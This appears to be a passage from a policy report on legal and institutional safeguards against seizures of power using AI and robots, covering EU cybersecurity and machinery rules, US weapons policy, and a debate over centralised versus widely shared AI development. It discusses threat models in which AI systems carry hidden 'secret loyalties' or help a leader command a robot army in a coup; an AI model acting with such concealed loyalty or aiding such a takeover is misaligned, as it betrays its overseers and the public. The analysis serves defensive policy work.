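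Reporting has already begun. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that this applies even to products the manufacturer no longer supports. As with China's reporting rule, officials will learn about flaws that have not yet been fixed. But the European rule covers only flaws that someone is already exploiting, and the warnings normally go to several countries' response teams, so it is harder for one government to exploit a flaw in secret.

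The Machinery Regulation deals with safety. A lost connection must not create danger, according to the farm machinery association CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*. Machines must also record every intervention, authorised or not, in the software they need to operate safely, according to Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*. This record could expose a dishonest engineer, though probably only after the engineer's update had taken effect.

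Manufacturers asked for the cybersecurity rules to start almost 11 months later. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports their estimate that compliance would cost more than €1 million for each type of machine platform, and up to €5 million extra for some firms. Trade unions replied that companies had known about the dangers of remote access for years. In August 2026, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gave the original start date.

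Military rules are looser. For several years, American law has required major weapons programmes to use modular designs with open interfaces where practicable, which makes it easier to replace one supplier's component with another's. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, and its deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case. Neither the law nor the directive requires AI from several independent developers.

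| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reports of exploited flaws | EU law since 11 September 2026 |
| Remote supervision and software records for machines | EU law from 20 January 2027 |
| Security updates that owners can refuse | EU law from 11 December 2027 |
| Detailed rules for AI that keeps machines safe | Commission must adopt them by 2 August 2028 |
| Open, modular designs for major US weapons | US law, where practicable |
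| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Pentagon policy |
| Several independent AI developers for military robots | Proposal |
| Approval of large robot operations by several officials | Proposal |
| Law-following AI as a condition of US government funding | Proposal |

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but thinks they would still help. Some would-be plotters might act if they found themselves in sole command of a robot army, but wouldn't spend years dismantling the rules that prevented it. Removing a rule also warns other people. Forethought adds that a government can't change a supplier's contract by itself, though officials who control the supplier's export licences can put a lot of pressure on it to agree.

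### Wider access or one secure project

People who worry about concentrated power disagree about how widely to share the most capable AI, including AI that could design, hack or command robots. Forethought wants many parties to have access, within and across countries. If a single project led the field, outsiders would know too little to find a secret loyalty in its systems, and no rival AI could monitor them. The army would depend on one supplier, so one hidden flaw could affect all its robots. The project would also face no competitive pressure to share.

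The case for centralisation starts from the danger of having many users. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from simple materials, so a tiny proportion of people would be enough to destroy cities. If each holder of a dangerous capability has an independent 1% chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one will do so is about 10% with ten holders and 63% with a hundred.

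Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a government-led project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought private laboratories could not protect their work from Chinese spies, and that an established chain of command with constitutional checks was safer than trusting a company's chief executive. A single project could also slow down to make its systems safe without losing to a domestic rival. Forethought accepts that centralisation could improve security and reduce racing, but objects that whoever controlled the project would have an enormous advantage over everyone else.

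Davidson said on AXRP that a very carefully designed central project could carry a lower coup risk than the largely unregulated system at the time. He thought several regulated projects would be safer still.

The two camps can agree on some capabilities. Forethought would share strategic advice widely but restrict weapons research and, at first, hacking tools. Similarly, everyone can have access to robot repair manuals, while commands to armed robots can require several people's approval.

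This doesn't settle who should develop the AI. Several companies can check each other's robots only if their abilities are similar, and a central project is safer than a private monopoly only if courts and legislators can really inspect it. If one company pulled far ahead, the choice would be to leave it alone or put it under government control, and neither would give outsiders an equally capable AI to check its work.
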